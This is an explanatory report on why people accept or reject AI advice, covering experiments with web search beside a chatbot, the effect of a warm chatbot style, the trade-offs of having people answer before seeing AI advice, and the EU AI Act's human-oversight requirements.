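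These results suggest that evidence is more useful than explanations, but they don't prove it, because every participant could open the documents. A group without the documents would have shown how much the evidence helped. Participants could also choose to do more research without actually having to do it, so they may have rejected verdicts more readily than someone with a deadline would.

### Web search beside the chatbot

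In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people had a web search button beside the chatbot, but many still relied on the chatbot's wrong answers. Browser extension records show that 82 of the 199 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 visited none. The chatbot had linked to only about 1% of the ordinary pages participants opened.

People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. The researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results, so someone who searched could easily find a page that agreed with the chatbot and stop there. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

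People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. But the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more of these tools, so the advantage may come from the kind of person who consults them. The experiment does show that a search button isn't enough to stop people from accepting wrong answers, but it can't show whether the button reduced reliance, because no group had only the chatbot.

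Yazan and colleagues found that a chatbot's warm style raised people's estimated odds of agreeing with its wrong answers to about 2.1 times the odds with a neutral style. They emphasize this result, but the estimate for right answers was similar, at 1.9 times. The increase for right answers could be due to chance. Still, warmth probably made people more likely to agree in general, so a more neutral chatbot might reduce acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. The researchers found no significant effect of warmth on accuracy.

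### What caution costs

People already reject a lot of correct AI advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. People kept their answer in 80% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, but switched in only 34% of cases where the AI was right and they were wrong.

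Some people reject AI advice even when they know it is better than their own judgment. In a study of how people's concern for their image affects their use of AI, participants replaced some recommendations from an AI they knew to be 85% accurate, though their own answers were right only about 25% of the time (*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, 2025).

As AI improves, caution prevents fewer errors and risks making people reject more correct advice. In Yan's experiment, answering before getting the AI's advice raised the share of correct decisions by 16.2 points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by 1 point when the advice was right. If both effects were real and didn't change with the AI's accuracy, answering first would improve decisions overall only if the AI was right less than about 94% of the time (16.2 ÷ 17.2). If the true loss were 12 points, the threshold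 would be about 57%.

Answering a question before seeing the AI's advice prevents fewer mistakes when the AI is rarely wrong. In Yan's experiment, where half of the advice was wrong, people avoided following one wrong recommendation for about every ten times they answered first. If 1% of the advice had been wrong, they would have had to answer first nearly 500 times to avoid one. Few people would do that for everyday questions, so answering first makes most sense when a mistake would be serious.

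People may also dislike the extra effort. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants rated the forcing designs as more complex but were not significantly less willing to use them often. The people who most liked a system tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. A company that chooses designs by how much users like them could therefore pick one that encourages overreliance.

Berger and colleagues suggest having a person and an AI answer separately and, if they disagree, having a second person decide without seeing the AI's answer, so that nobody has to judge the AI's advice. When the researchers applied this method to the ten datasets, it was more accurate on every one than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.5 points on average. It let through more of the AI's mistakes but made better use of its right answers. The method needed a second person in 22–49% of cases, which a hospital might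 be able to provide but someone using a chatbot at home probably can't.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to stay aware of automation bias, and to disregard or override the system's output. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and policing, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone asks it for advice.

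When lawmakers passed the Act in 2024, they set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Anyone who has to comply may need to check which dates are now in force.

Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. General warnings have had weak effects, although students in Skitka's study followed about a third fewer wrong instructions after the researchers explained the errors to them. The power to override a system helps only if overseers can tell when it is wrong. In the data Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with the AI rejected most of its correct advice.

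### Do the effects last?

None of these experiments tested a remedy for months, and most lasted a single session. Yan invited the teachers back for another test after about two weeks, but they took it without AI, so it could not show whether they still resisted wrong advice.

Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's answer could well become less effective with repetition, because they may start entering whatever comes to mind.
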